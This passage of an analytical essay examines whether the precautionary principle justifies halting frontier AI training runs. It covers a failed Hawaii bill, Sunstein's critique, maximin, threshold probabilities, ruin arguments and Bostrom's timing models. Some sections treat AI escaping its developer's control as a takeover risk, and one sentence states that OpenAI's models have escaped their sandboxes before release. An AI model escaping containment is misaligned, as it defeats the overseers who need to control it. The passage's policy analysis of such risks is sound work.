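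The last part of the definition is very close to one that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). Sunstein defined the strong version of the principle in order to attack it. The bill adds the word "substantial" and leaves out his clause about regulating even when the economic costs are high.

*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that such a principle requires inventors to prove that their product "will never ever cause anyone anywhere harm". Fire and the wheel would have failed that test. The criticism is fair to the bill's definition, which has no exception for small or unlikely harms, but less fair to the rest of the bill, which directed the office to take a "risk-based approach" and demand more from the developers of riskier products. The bill called this a "higher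 burden of proof", though it was really a higher standard of proof. The bill didn't set that standard for any product, so a developer could not have known what would count as proof.

The drafting had other gaps. The main provision is headed "prior written approval required", but its text requires only that the developer submit proof, not that anyone approve it. The drafters left the size of the fine blank. The ban also applied only to deployment. The office could have written rules about development, but until it did, a company could have trained a frontier model in Honolulu without submitting any proof.

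The bill failed within a month. In *Senate Bill 2572 Relating to Artificial Intelligence*, Murdock (2024), the state's chief information officer, opposed it on behalf of his office. Two Senate committees deferred it on February 15, 2024, according to *HI SB2572* (2024), a page on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan. The University of Hawaii's *Legislature tackles artificial intelligence* reported that the House reduced a similar bill to a proposal for a working group.

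The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reintroduced the Senate bill almost unchanged in January 2026. Civil Beat's *SB 2923* (2026), a page from a Honolulu news outlet's bill tracker, lists it as failed, with no action after its referral to committees on January 30. In July 2026, the governor signed a different AI bill. A late Hawaii Legislature draft of that law requires disclosure when people might mistake a chatbot for a human, a much lighter duty than proving that the chatbot is safe.

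### Sunstein's argument that the principle forbids everything

Sunstein has no quarrel with the Rio rule, which he calls unobjectionable and important. He also agrees that a small chance of complete disaster can justify regulation. His target is the strong version, and he describes it charitably by assuming that a risk needs some minimal scientific plausibility before it counts. His complaint is that this version gives no guidance at all:

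1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Activities such as nuclear power and genetic engineering create such risks, so the principle forbids them.
3. Regulating those activities also creates such risks, so the principle forbids the regulation.
4. Leaving things as they are has risks too, so the principle forbids inaction.
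5. A principle that forbids every option can't help anyone choose among them.

The third step is the one that needs support, and Sunstein describes several ways regulation creates risks. It can deprive people of benefits that would have saved their lives. Requiring long testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from them. Regulation can also push people towards a more dangerous substitute, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal. And because regulation costs money, it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

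Arsenic in drinking water shows how the last effect could work. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst assumptions, arsenic might kill more than 100 people a year under the old limit, but the new limit might save as few as six and would cost over $200 million a year. Some researchers estimated that every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death by making people poorer. If so, the new limit would cause about 29 deaths a year (200 ÷ 7), possibly more than it prevented. A higher estimate of $50 million per death gives only four. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these figures and acknowledges that researchers dispute the whole effect, but a disputed risk is enough to trigger the strong principle.

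A halt to frontier training would create risks in the same ways. Reason lists new medicines, self-driving cars and safer materials among the things AI could bring sooner, so a halt could lead to deaths that these would have prevented. If one careful company halts, a less careful one may take the lead and train a similar model with weaker containment. A long ban on a large industry could also make many people poorer. Because all of these risks are at least plausible, an official who took the strong principle literally would have to forbid both the training run, which might cause a catastrophe, and the halt, which might lead to deaths.

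This is a good argument against the strong principle as a general guide to policy, but it doesn't show that a reversed burden is unworkable for one kind of activity. A law that prohibits a frontier run until the developer has shown that the risk is acceptable is clear, because it doesn't also apply to halts, medicines or coal. Sunstein could fairly ask why the law singles out frontier runs when halting them is also risky. Its defenders would have to show that the risks of the run are worse, or that the developer is better placed to produce evidence about them, and calling the law precautionary doesn't establish either.

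### Why people think it gives guidance

If the strong principle forbids everything, it's puzzling that so many people think it tells them what to do. Sunstein's psychological explanation is that people notice some risks and overlook others, so the principle seems to forbid only the actions whose risks they have noticed.

One cause is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily it comes to mind. People worry more about plane crashes than heat waves, although heat waves can be more dangerous. Another is loss aversion. People dislike losses much more than they like equivalent gains, so they pay more attention to the harm a new technology might do than to the benefits they would miss without it. They may also neglect probability and think only about how terrible the outcome would be. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents took precautions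 that involved extra driving, which Sunstein thinks probably put them in more danger. Finally, many people believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human intervention.

These explanations fit AI unevenly. Many people have seen films in which machines take over, but nobody can identify the patient who will die because a drug arrives two years late. But no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody remembers one, and people who use chatbots every day without trouble may find the danger hard to imagine. The belief that nature is benign helps explain the fear of genetically modified crops, but it has little to do with the fear that a model will help someone build a weapon.

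Psychology can also support precaution. Officials may ignore dangers that won't appear while they are in office, and people tend to be too optimistic about risks to themselves. Sunstein concedes that the principle might sometimes correct such errors, but adds that people also neglect interests on the other side, such as those of poor people who would benefit from cheaper food. In *Uncertainty*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2012) reports supporters' reply that the principle may correct defects in how people think about probability. Biases can explain why people fear frontier training or fail to fear it, but they don't show how dangerous a training run would be.

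### Can the principle be repaired?

Sandin and colleagues defend the principle against the charge that it is absolutist, meaning that it makes officials take absurdly unlikely harms seriously. They imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives a person one chance in ten billion billion of getting cancer over a 70-year life. Officials who had to prevent every possible cancer would have to ban it. Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative statement of the principle that goes this far, and they suggest two ways to exclude such cases. A legislature can specify how strong the evidence must be before officials act. It can also adopt a *de minimis* rule, which lets officials ignore harms below a certain probability.

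To apply a *de minimis* rule, officials only need to know whether a risk's probability is below the cutoff. Before a frontier training run, they may not be able to tell even that. A reviewer who can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 5% can't tell whether it is below a 0.1% cutoff.

Excluding tiny risks does not fully answer Sunstein, because the risks of halting a training run may also be well above any sensible cutoff. Sandin and colleagues address this in their reply to a different charge, that caution about one danger leads people to create new ones. They argue that this happens only when the decision-maker frames the problem too narrowly, and that other decision rules fail in the same way. For example, a cost-benefit analyst who forgot to count the lives a new drug would save would also get a bad answer.

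The Wingspread Statement requires an examination of the "full range of alternatives, including no action", which was meant to prevent such narrow framing. Sunstein omits this requirement when he quotes the statement, and the omission makes the statement look more one-sided than it is. But an official who considers going ahead with a run, halting it and several compromises, and finds them all risky, still needs some way to choose.

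The philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, which for him means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it doesn't also forbid it. If several precautions pass this test, the most efficient is the one with the fewest bad side effects.

Suppose officials adopt a version of the precautionary principle that requires them to prevent any act for which there is a credible account of how it could kill a million people. A frontier training run might qualify. But if one company's halt would give a reckless rival the lead, there may be an equally credible account of how the halt could kill as many, and this version of the principle then can't justify it. A halt that bound all the leading companies would avoid this objection, although officials would still have to ask whether delaying medical progress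 could kill a million people. Requirements for sealed computers and pauses for testing would probably pass more easily. If they gave nearly as much protection as a ban, they would be the more efficient choice.

The result depends on the damage and knowledge conditions, so someone still has to choose and defend them. But Steel's test stops that person from applying a strict condition to the run and a lax one to the halt. The test also brings Steel close to Sunstein, who had suggested revising the principle so that officials pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh the risks on all sides.

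### Gardiner and the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the principle by limiting when it applies. He imagines choosing between option A, where you either receive $100 or are shot, and option B, where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the better choice. This choice follows the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

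Maximin often gives bad advice, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
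2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are credible.

Gardiner argued that climate change plausibly meets these conditions. A frontier training run that might cause a catastrophe arguably meets all of them except the second, because developers and many of their customers expect enormous gains from more capable models and care a great deal about those gains. Supporters of a pause can reply that it only postpones the gains. That reply is stronger for a three-month pause than for an indefinite ban, though even a short pause may mean that some people die before a treatment arrives.

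The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the second condition differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain can outweigh them. On this view, people could care very much about cheaper medicine and still refuse to risk extinction for it. Martin Peterson, who had helped to write the 2002 defence of the principle, argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* rejects three of his premises, one of them because some outcomes may be impossible to trade off against each other. But if no gain could justify even a tiny chance of extinction, people would have to give up almost everything. Aldred's view therefore needs Gardiner's fourth condition to exclude far-fetched threats.

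The best choice about AI under maximin also depends on what other developers will do. The values in the following table are invented, and 0 represents the world as it is now.

| Decision | If models of this kind are safe | If they are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Start the run | 10 | −100 |
| Halt, and nobody else trains such a model | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, and a rival trains one | 8 | −100 |

If nobody else would train such a model, maximin favours the halt, because the worst outcome of halting is 0 instead of −100. But if a rival would train one anyway, the worst outcome is −100 whatever the company does, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

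Some writers prefer minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. An option's shortfall in a given state of the world is the difference between its result and the best result available in that state. Without a rival, the company could fall short by 100 if it starts the run but only by 10 if it halts, so the rule favours halting. With a rival, starting the run never falls short and halting could fall short by 2, so the rule favours starting. The example assumes that the rival won't change its plans. If the company's halt persuaded the rival to halt too, the choice would again be the one in the first two rows.

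Farber recommends taking the best case into account as well as the worst. Officials choose a weight α between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic they want to be, and then value each option as follows:

value = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

When α is 1, this is the same as maximin. For the run in the table, the value is 10 − 110α. If nobody else would train such a model, a halt is worth 0, so officials would allow the run only if α were below about 0.09. α measures an attitude, not the probability of catastrophe, and Farber thinks the responsible officials should choose it openly instead of leaving it buried in technical analysis. Choosing it openly wouldn't end the dispute over AI, since people who disagree about frontier training would probably disagree about α too. They would also disagree about the −100, which could be far too small for an outcome such as extinction.

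### Sunstein's own precautionary principles

After rejecting the strong principle, Sunstein proposed two narrower ones. One of them, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, is based on the value of keeping options open. An investor may pay for the right to buy a building next year because by then she will know more about what it's worth. Similarly, a society that is still learning how serious a danger is may reasonably pay extra to avoid an irreversible loss. Sunstein noted that precautions can be irreversible too, since nobody gets back the money spent on them.

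For AI, this principle supports caution most clearly before a company releases a model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies. It gives weaker support for forbidding a training run that the developer can stop at any point, unless the model might escape before the developer notices the danger. A developer that halts can usually resume later, but it may never regain its lead.

Farber describes the versions of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle as increasingly stringent. Under the mildest, regulators multiply the size of a disaster by its probability and take the result seriously, even when the probability is so low that people would normally ignore it. A stricter version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back. Under the strictest, regulators eliminate the worst case when they can't assign probabilities.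 Sunstein doesn't exempt any version from his original criticism, so regulators must still ask what the precaution would cost and whether it could cause a catastrophe of its own.

### Maximin and AI

More recently, Sunstein has examined when it makes sense to use maximin under Knightian uncertainty, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, even though the dogs may face real uncertainty. He also rejects the objection that only infinitely risk-averse people would use maximin, because it assumes they know the probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty they don't.

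One of Sunstein's examples is the chance that AI will do horrific harm within the next 50 years. He asks whether the right number is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and suggests that nobody has a good basis for an answer. Yet he thinks pure uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation, because officials can often at least say that a risk is, for instance, between 1% and 5%. Sometimes they don't need probabilities at all. If certain uses of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake even if the benefits were at the low end.

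Where officials can't assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense under three conditions. The worst outcome of one option must be much worse than the worst outcome of the other, the possible gains from the two options must not be hugely different, and choosing the safer option must not cause extremely significant losses. He warns that a society that spent a fortune to eliminate one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left to deal with other hazards, including very bad ones that had a 90% chance of happening.

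Sunstein writes that if aggressive measures against AI's risks are justified, one reason is that the harms could be catastrophic and nobody can yet assign probabilities to the worst cases. He doesn't say that such measures are justified, and he adds that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which makes it hard to satisfy his own conditions for maximin.

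At the end of his discussion, Sunstein leans further towards precaution. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, though he accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions. He names AI as one of the problems to which this could apply, but he never argues that waiting to learn more about AI would be imprudent. For a frontier run, much of the disagreement is about whether it would be. He also doesn't specify the protective measures, call for a halt to training, or propose that developers bear the burden of proof. A government could follow his advice by requiring strong containment for every frontier run and still have to prove that a particular run was too dangerous before forbidding it.

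## Arguments from unequal stakes

Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is. Anyone willing to estimate the chance of catastrophe, even roughly, can argue for caution in a different way, by comparing the harm from the two possible errors. A false alarm deprives people of the model's benefits, but a missed danger may harm them far more. Even a small chance of catastrophe could then be reason enough to stop.

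### The threshold probability

Let *p* be the probability that a run causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss from a missed danger, and *B* the loss from a false alarm, which is mainly the benefit people go without. If officials allow the run, the expected loss is *pL*. If they stop it, they lose *B* only if the run would have been safe, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping has the lower expected loss when

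*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which rearranges to

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability.

Suppose a missed danger is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, so that *B* = 1 and *L* = 500. The threshold is then 1/501, or about 0.2%. A 2% chance of catastrophe is well above that, and allowing the run would have an expected loss of 10, compared with 0.98 for stopping it. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *B* or *L* for a frontier run. The threshold depends only on their ratio. It would be 10% if a missed danger were 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and about one in a million if a missed danger were a million times as bad.

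The same reasoning applies to criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Unequal stakes protect the defendant in a trial but would restrict the developer in the case of AI. A classical liberal who accepts the reasoning in court must therefore dispute the figures for AI or argue that expected harm is the wrong basis for coercing anyone.

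The threshold sets how strong the evidence must be, but not who must supply it or who loses when a reviewer can't settle on an estimate.

Even then, unequal stakes matter indirectly. Suppose a reviewer can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%. If she gives the higher figure a weight of only 4%, her average is about 0.21%, which is over the threshold. With a threshold this low, doubt tends to favour stopping. But if she is unwilling to give the two figures weights, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

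### Price's rule

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This follows from the formula, because the threshold falls as *L* rises. Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction) as fearmongering. He thought the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be so sure.

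Price takes his benchmark from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. By the formula, a threshold of one in 10 million means extinction is about 10 million times as bad as going without the model. Some people would put the multiple much higher, but no developer could come close to demonstrating even this level of safety before a training run.

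Price also writes that unequal stakes "properly lead to asymmetric burdens of proof", giving the criminal trial as an example. The prosecution has both the burden of proof and a high standard to meet, so the example doesn't separate the two. His argument mainly supports unequal standards, under which someone who wants to dismiss the risk needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants others to take it seriously.

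He asks whether the experts who dismiss the risk have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose an expert is 99% sure of her argument that a run is harmless, but thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the argument is wrong. Her overall estimate should then be 0.3%, which is above the 0.2% threshold.

A risk can justify some precautions without justifying a ban, because *B* depends on what officials propose to do, so each measure has its own threshold. If a month of testing would catch the danger and costs a hundredth as much as stopping the run, the threshold for requiring the testing is about 0.002%.

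### Delay and irreversibility

The formula treats the decision as final, but a delay keeps both options open, unlike a catastrophe. Sunstein's principle for irreversible harms relies on the value of keeping options open, which economists call quasi-option value. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes the classic case, from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in which a society has to decide whether to develop a wilderness while it is still learning what the land is worth untouched. It can build later if it waits, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built, so the case for building now is weaker than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest.

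The same idea applies to a training run. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, half the threshold. The expected loss is then 0.5 if officials allow the run and about 1 if they stop it permanently, so they would allow it. Now suppose they can also delay the run for a year, which adds a loss of 0.1, and that by the end of the year everyone will know whether it is safe. Delaying has an expected loss of about 0.1, less than either of the other choices. It is better than starting at once whenever *p* is above 0.1/(0.1 + 500), or about 0.02%, which is a tenth of the risk that would justify a permanent stop.

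All of that value comes from learning. If nobody learns anything during the year, the delay loses 0.1 and the decision is unchanged. By the argument from discovery, people might learn little from a pause before any training begins, because there is no model to study, but much more from a pause between stages, when engineers can test a saved copy.

Kaivanto also describes work by Gollier and colleagues (2000) on cases where present actions can irreversibly raise future risk. They found that if people expect to learn more, greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early measures. This is the opposite of the common complaint that regulators should wait until the science is clearer.

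### The ruin argument

For one class of dangers, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, set aside the comparison of costs altogether. They call these dangers ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. They would use the precautionary principle only against harm that could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For local harms they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

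1. A small risk of ruin can look reasonable if people take it once.
2. The same reasoning makes the next such risk look reasonable, so people keep taking them.
3. If each risk has the same probability *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.
4. Ruin also lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and even a tiny probability of infinite harm outweighs any finite gain.
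5. So nobody should take an action that could end in ruin, and whoever proposes one must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

The third step exposes a weakness in judging training runs one at a time. If each run has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 runs is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. After 350 runs it is about 50%. A regulator that approved every run just under the threshold could therefore allow a large total risk.

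However, ruin becomes certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If the first run had a 0.2% risk and each later run were half as risky as the one before, the total risk would stay below 0.4% no matter how many runs there were. Developers hope that better safety methods will lower the risk in this way. But their models are also becoming more capable, so the risk could rise from one run to the next.

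The fourth step is harder to defend. If *L* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and no developer could show that the risk is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are effectively zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, but a new AI model has no such record.

Treating extinction as an infinite harm also makes it impossible to compare continuing a run with halting it. Suppose halting leaves some chance that humanity will die out in a pandemic that an AI model would have helped to stop. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't rank them. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper on how American agencies should treat extreme risks, calls it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, and points out that individuals accept some risk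 of death for the sake of other things.

Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops but thought the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. Under their rule, the main question about a frontier training run would be whether a failure could spread worldwide and be irreversible. The rule wouldn't cover a model that gives bad legal advice, but it might cover one that could escape its developer's control. They would also reject a long series of harmless runs as proof of safety, because evidence of a ruinous risk can come too late to prevent the ruin.

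### The cost of waiting

The threshold is low only if *L* is much larger than *B*, and some people think the benefits of advanced AI are too large for that to be true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done calculations that support both sides. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarizes his 2003 work as showing that even a very long delay in technological development could in theory be best if it lowered the risk of extinction. That calculation takes an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. They would lose a very long future to extinction but only a small part of it to a delay.

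The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People could then expect to live for about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

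(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This is the threshold formula with different numbers. Each person loses 1,360 years from a false alarm and 40 from a missed danger, so the threshold is 1,360/(1,360 + 40), or 97%. Bostrom and someone who would stop at 0.2% could therefore agree on the formula. In the earlier example a missed danger was 500 times as bad as a false alarm, while here it is about 0.03 times as bad.

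The 97% figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People also shouldn't necessarily accept a gamble just because it raises life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

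The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial, since many people who want a halt would accept a delay. In a second model, Bostrom lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances and calculates how long to wait. Here are some of the results for a risk that falls by 10% a year:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay when future years count in full | Best delay when people discount the future by 3% a year |
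|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The delays are fairly short because 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If the risk is 1%, more people would die during a one-year pause than the pause could be expected to save, even if it removed the risk completely. The results can also change sharply with the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately when future years count in full, but never to launch when people discount them by 3% a year.

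These results apply less to the next frontier run than to superintelligence. A somewhat better model probably won't let anyone live for 1,400 years, so its *B* is much smaller. Bostrom also models the danger as occurring at a single moment of launch, but OpenAI's models have already escaped from their sandboxes before release. He thinks developers should often develop the new capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system. Someone who accepted this but still wanted developers to have to demonstrate safety would require it before deployment, not before training. Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

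People also differ in what they would gain from haste, since the old and the sick may die before a cautious launch, while the young can wait. But not all older people favor haste. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström, writing at 58, calls the paper's position abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

The loss from extinction may also be larger than a count of lives or years suggests. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) imagines an AI system equally likely to kill everyone or to double the number of people alive without making anyone's life worse. The expected population is the same whether or not anyone launches it. Baum asks whether humanity should be indifferent, and whether a 51% chance of success would be enough to go ahead. Anyone who would still refuse at 51% must think extinction is worse than the number of deaths alone implies.

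### When another developer would go ahead

The threshold formula assumes that stopping a run removes the danger. But if a rival would train a similar model instead, stopping leaves some risk *q*. The halt then lowers the probability of catastrophe only by *p* − *q*, so officials should stop the run only when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *B*

This version counts *B* in full, which makes almost no difference when *p* is small.

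With *B* = 1 and *L* = 500 as before, and *p* = 1%, the left side is 5 if *q* is zero, so officials should stop the run. If *q* is 0.9%, the left side is 0.5, so they should allow it. The verdict changes at *q* = 0.8%. A run whose risk is five times the original threshold can therefore still be the better choice if halting it would leave nearly as much risk.

Sometimes *q* may be larger than *p*. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AI system that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else, such as nuclear war. Halting would then make extinction more likely, so a larger *L* would strengthen the case for launching.

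A developer can easily misuse this correction. For the comparison to be fair, *p* must be the total probability of catastrophe if the run goes ahead, including the risk from rivals. Suppose the rival will train its model whatever the company does, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1.9% if both runs go ahead and 0.9% if the company halts. Halting removes almost all of the company's 1% risk, so officials should stop the run. The correction helps the company only if its run would replace the rival's or make it safer.

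*q* also depends on who has to halt. Five companies could each say, correctly, that the other four would carry on, and then all five would train their models. A law that stopped all five would make *q* much smaller, although it might not reach companies abroad.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could raise the remaining risk. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift work into the military, where it would be less open and safety work might be less competent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. Anyone who wants to stop a run therefore needs to estimate *q* as well as *p*, and *q* depends on how companies and governments would react.

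### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate *p*. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think that people mislead themselves when they put probabilities on nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots", and would discuss such dangers only through stories. The political theorist Jon Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that it's hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer.

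Phillips-Robins replies with Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned probabilities to events, and adds that officials can't avoid deciding. Someone who takes the New York subway acts as if an attack on it that day were very unlikely, whether or not she would name a figure. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should try to improve their estimates instead of abandoning them.

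This shows that every decision implies something about *p*, but it doesn't make the implied figure reliable. With the illustrative costs, an official who allows a run treats *p* as below 0.2%. That figure only restates the decision and isn't a further reason to accept it. If the state stops a company's run, the company can fairly ask for reasons it can check, and it can't check an official's hunch that the risk is 1%.

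Even people who know the same machine can disagree widely about its risk. Price recounts that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. A threshold of 0.2% would have allowed the shuttle to fly on the managers' figure but not on the engineers'. The engineers could at least test the shuttle's parts, which nobody can do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

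A rough estimate can be good enough. If all reasonable estimates lie between 1% and 50%, they are all above the 0.2% threshold, and officials don't have to choose among them. They have to choose only if the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which is also uncertain because people disagree about *B* and *L*.

*L* is especially hard to estimate because a few extreme disasters can do more damage than all the others combined. Phillips-Robins says this is true of pandemics, and uses the stock market to show how badly ordinary experience can mislead. If American share prices had followed a bell curve between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise would have been about 16%, but it was actually about 50%. An estimate of *L* based on typical accidents could likewise be far too low.

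### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If *L* is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify stopping almost anything. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a very small chance of creating a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could crush the planet into a dense ball. Richard Posner, an American judge, estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then have an expected cost of at least $600 million, which could rule out many experiments. Philosophers call it "Pascal's mugging" when someone can dictate what others do merely by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

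Physicists faced a case like this in 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb. According to Baum, some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceptionally small and wrote that further work was highly desirable, but the test went ahead.

Such reasoning is hard to reject on principle. Phillips-Robins describes a series of choices in which each option is slightly less likely to save lives than the one before, but would save far more if it worked. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends with a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who rejects the last option has to say which step was the mistake.

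Phillips-Robins answers that the more extravagant a claim is, the more likely someone has made an error, so its probability may fall faster than the stakes rise. On this view, officials should act on an unlikely danger only if they can also explain in ordinary terms why it is plausible.

This is a good objection against anyone who would stop a training run over a one-in-a-billion chance. It also creates some difficulty for Price's benchmark of one in 10 million. But it has little force against someone who can give good reasons for an estimate of 1%, because a risk that size isn't tiny. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

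### Economic models of the best pace

Economists have also studied how quickly a society should adopt a technology that could make it much richer or destroy it. In a 2024 model by Jones, which Bostrom summarizes, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more growth. But the planner will accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates, because people then gain years of life as well as goods.

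A 2020 model by Aschenbrenner offers another reason to favor speed. It assumes that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Faster growth may improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it raises the risk at first, because it shortens the period in which people can build doomsday technologies but can't yet afford to spend heavily on protection.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else will destroy humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research would reduce the launch risk by more than that year's background risk. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%.

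With the same launch risk and rate of safety progress, Bostrom's model gave a delay of about eight months. The results differ mainly because Bostrom counts each person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying, while Binder counts the much smaller chance that humanity dies out. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles, which is worrying if such people run AI companies.

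These calculations fix the best launch date in advance, but a developer can also learn about the danger as work continues. In another of Bostrom's models, the people in charge don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. They do best by launching earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if a bad result can delay the launch.

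### Precaution and the innovation principle

European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013 as a complement to the precautionary principle. Kaivanto uses the consequences of the two errors to show that mild versions of the two principles are compatible. Under the mild innovation principle, lawmakers must fully assess how a rule would affect innovation, which includes counting *B*. Under the Rio rule, they must not neglect *L* just because the science is uncertain. Lawmakers can do both, and neither principle assigns the burden of proof.

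Kaivanto's model comes from signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy signal should trigger an alarm. Officials look at imperfect evidence about an innovation and stop it if the evidence points strongly enough towards harm. In the notation used here, they should stop it if the evidence is more than

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*B*/*L*)

times as likely to appear when the innovation is dangerous as when it is safe. If the evidence is equally likely either way, this condition reduces to the original threshold, *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*). For a run with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and *B* and *L* as before, the value is about 0.2. Officials should then stop the run unless they have evidence that is at least five times as likely to come from a safe run as from a dangerous one.

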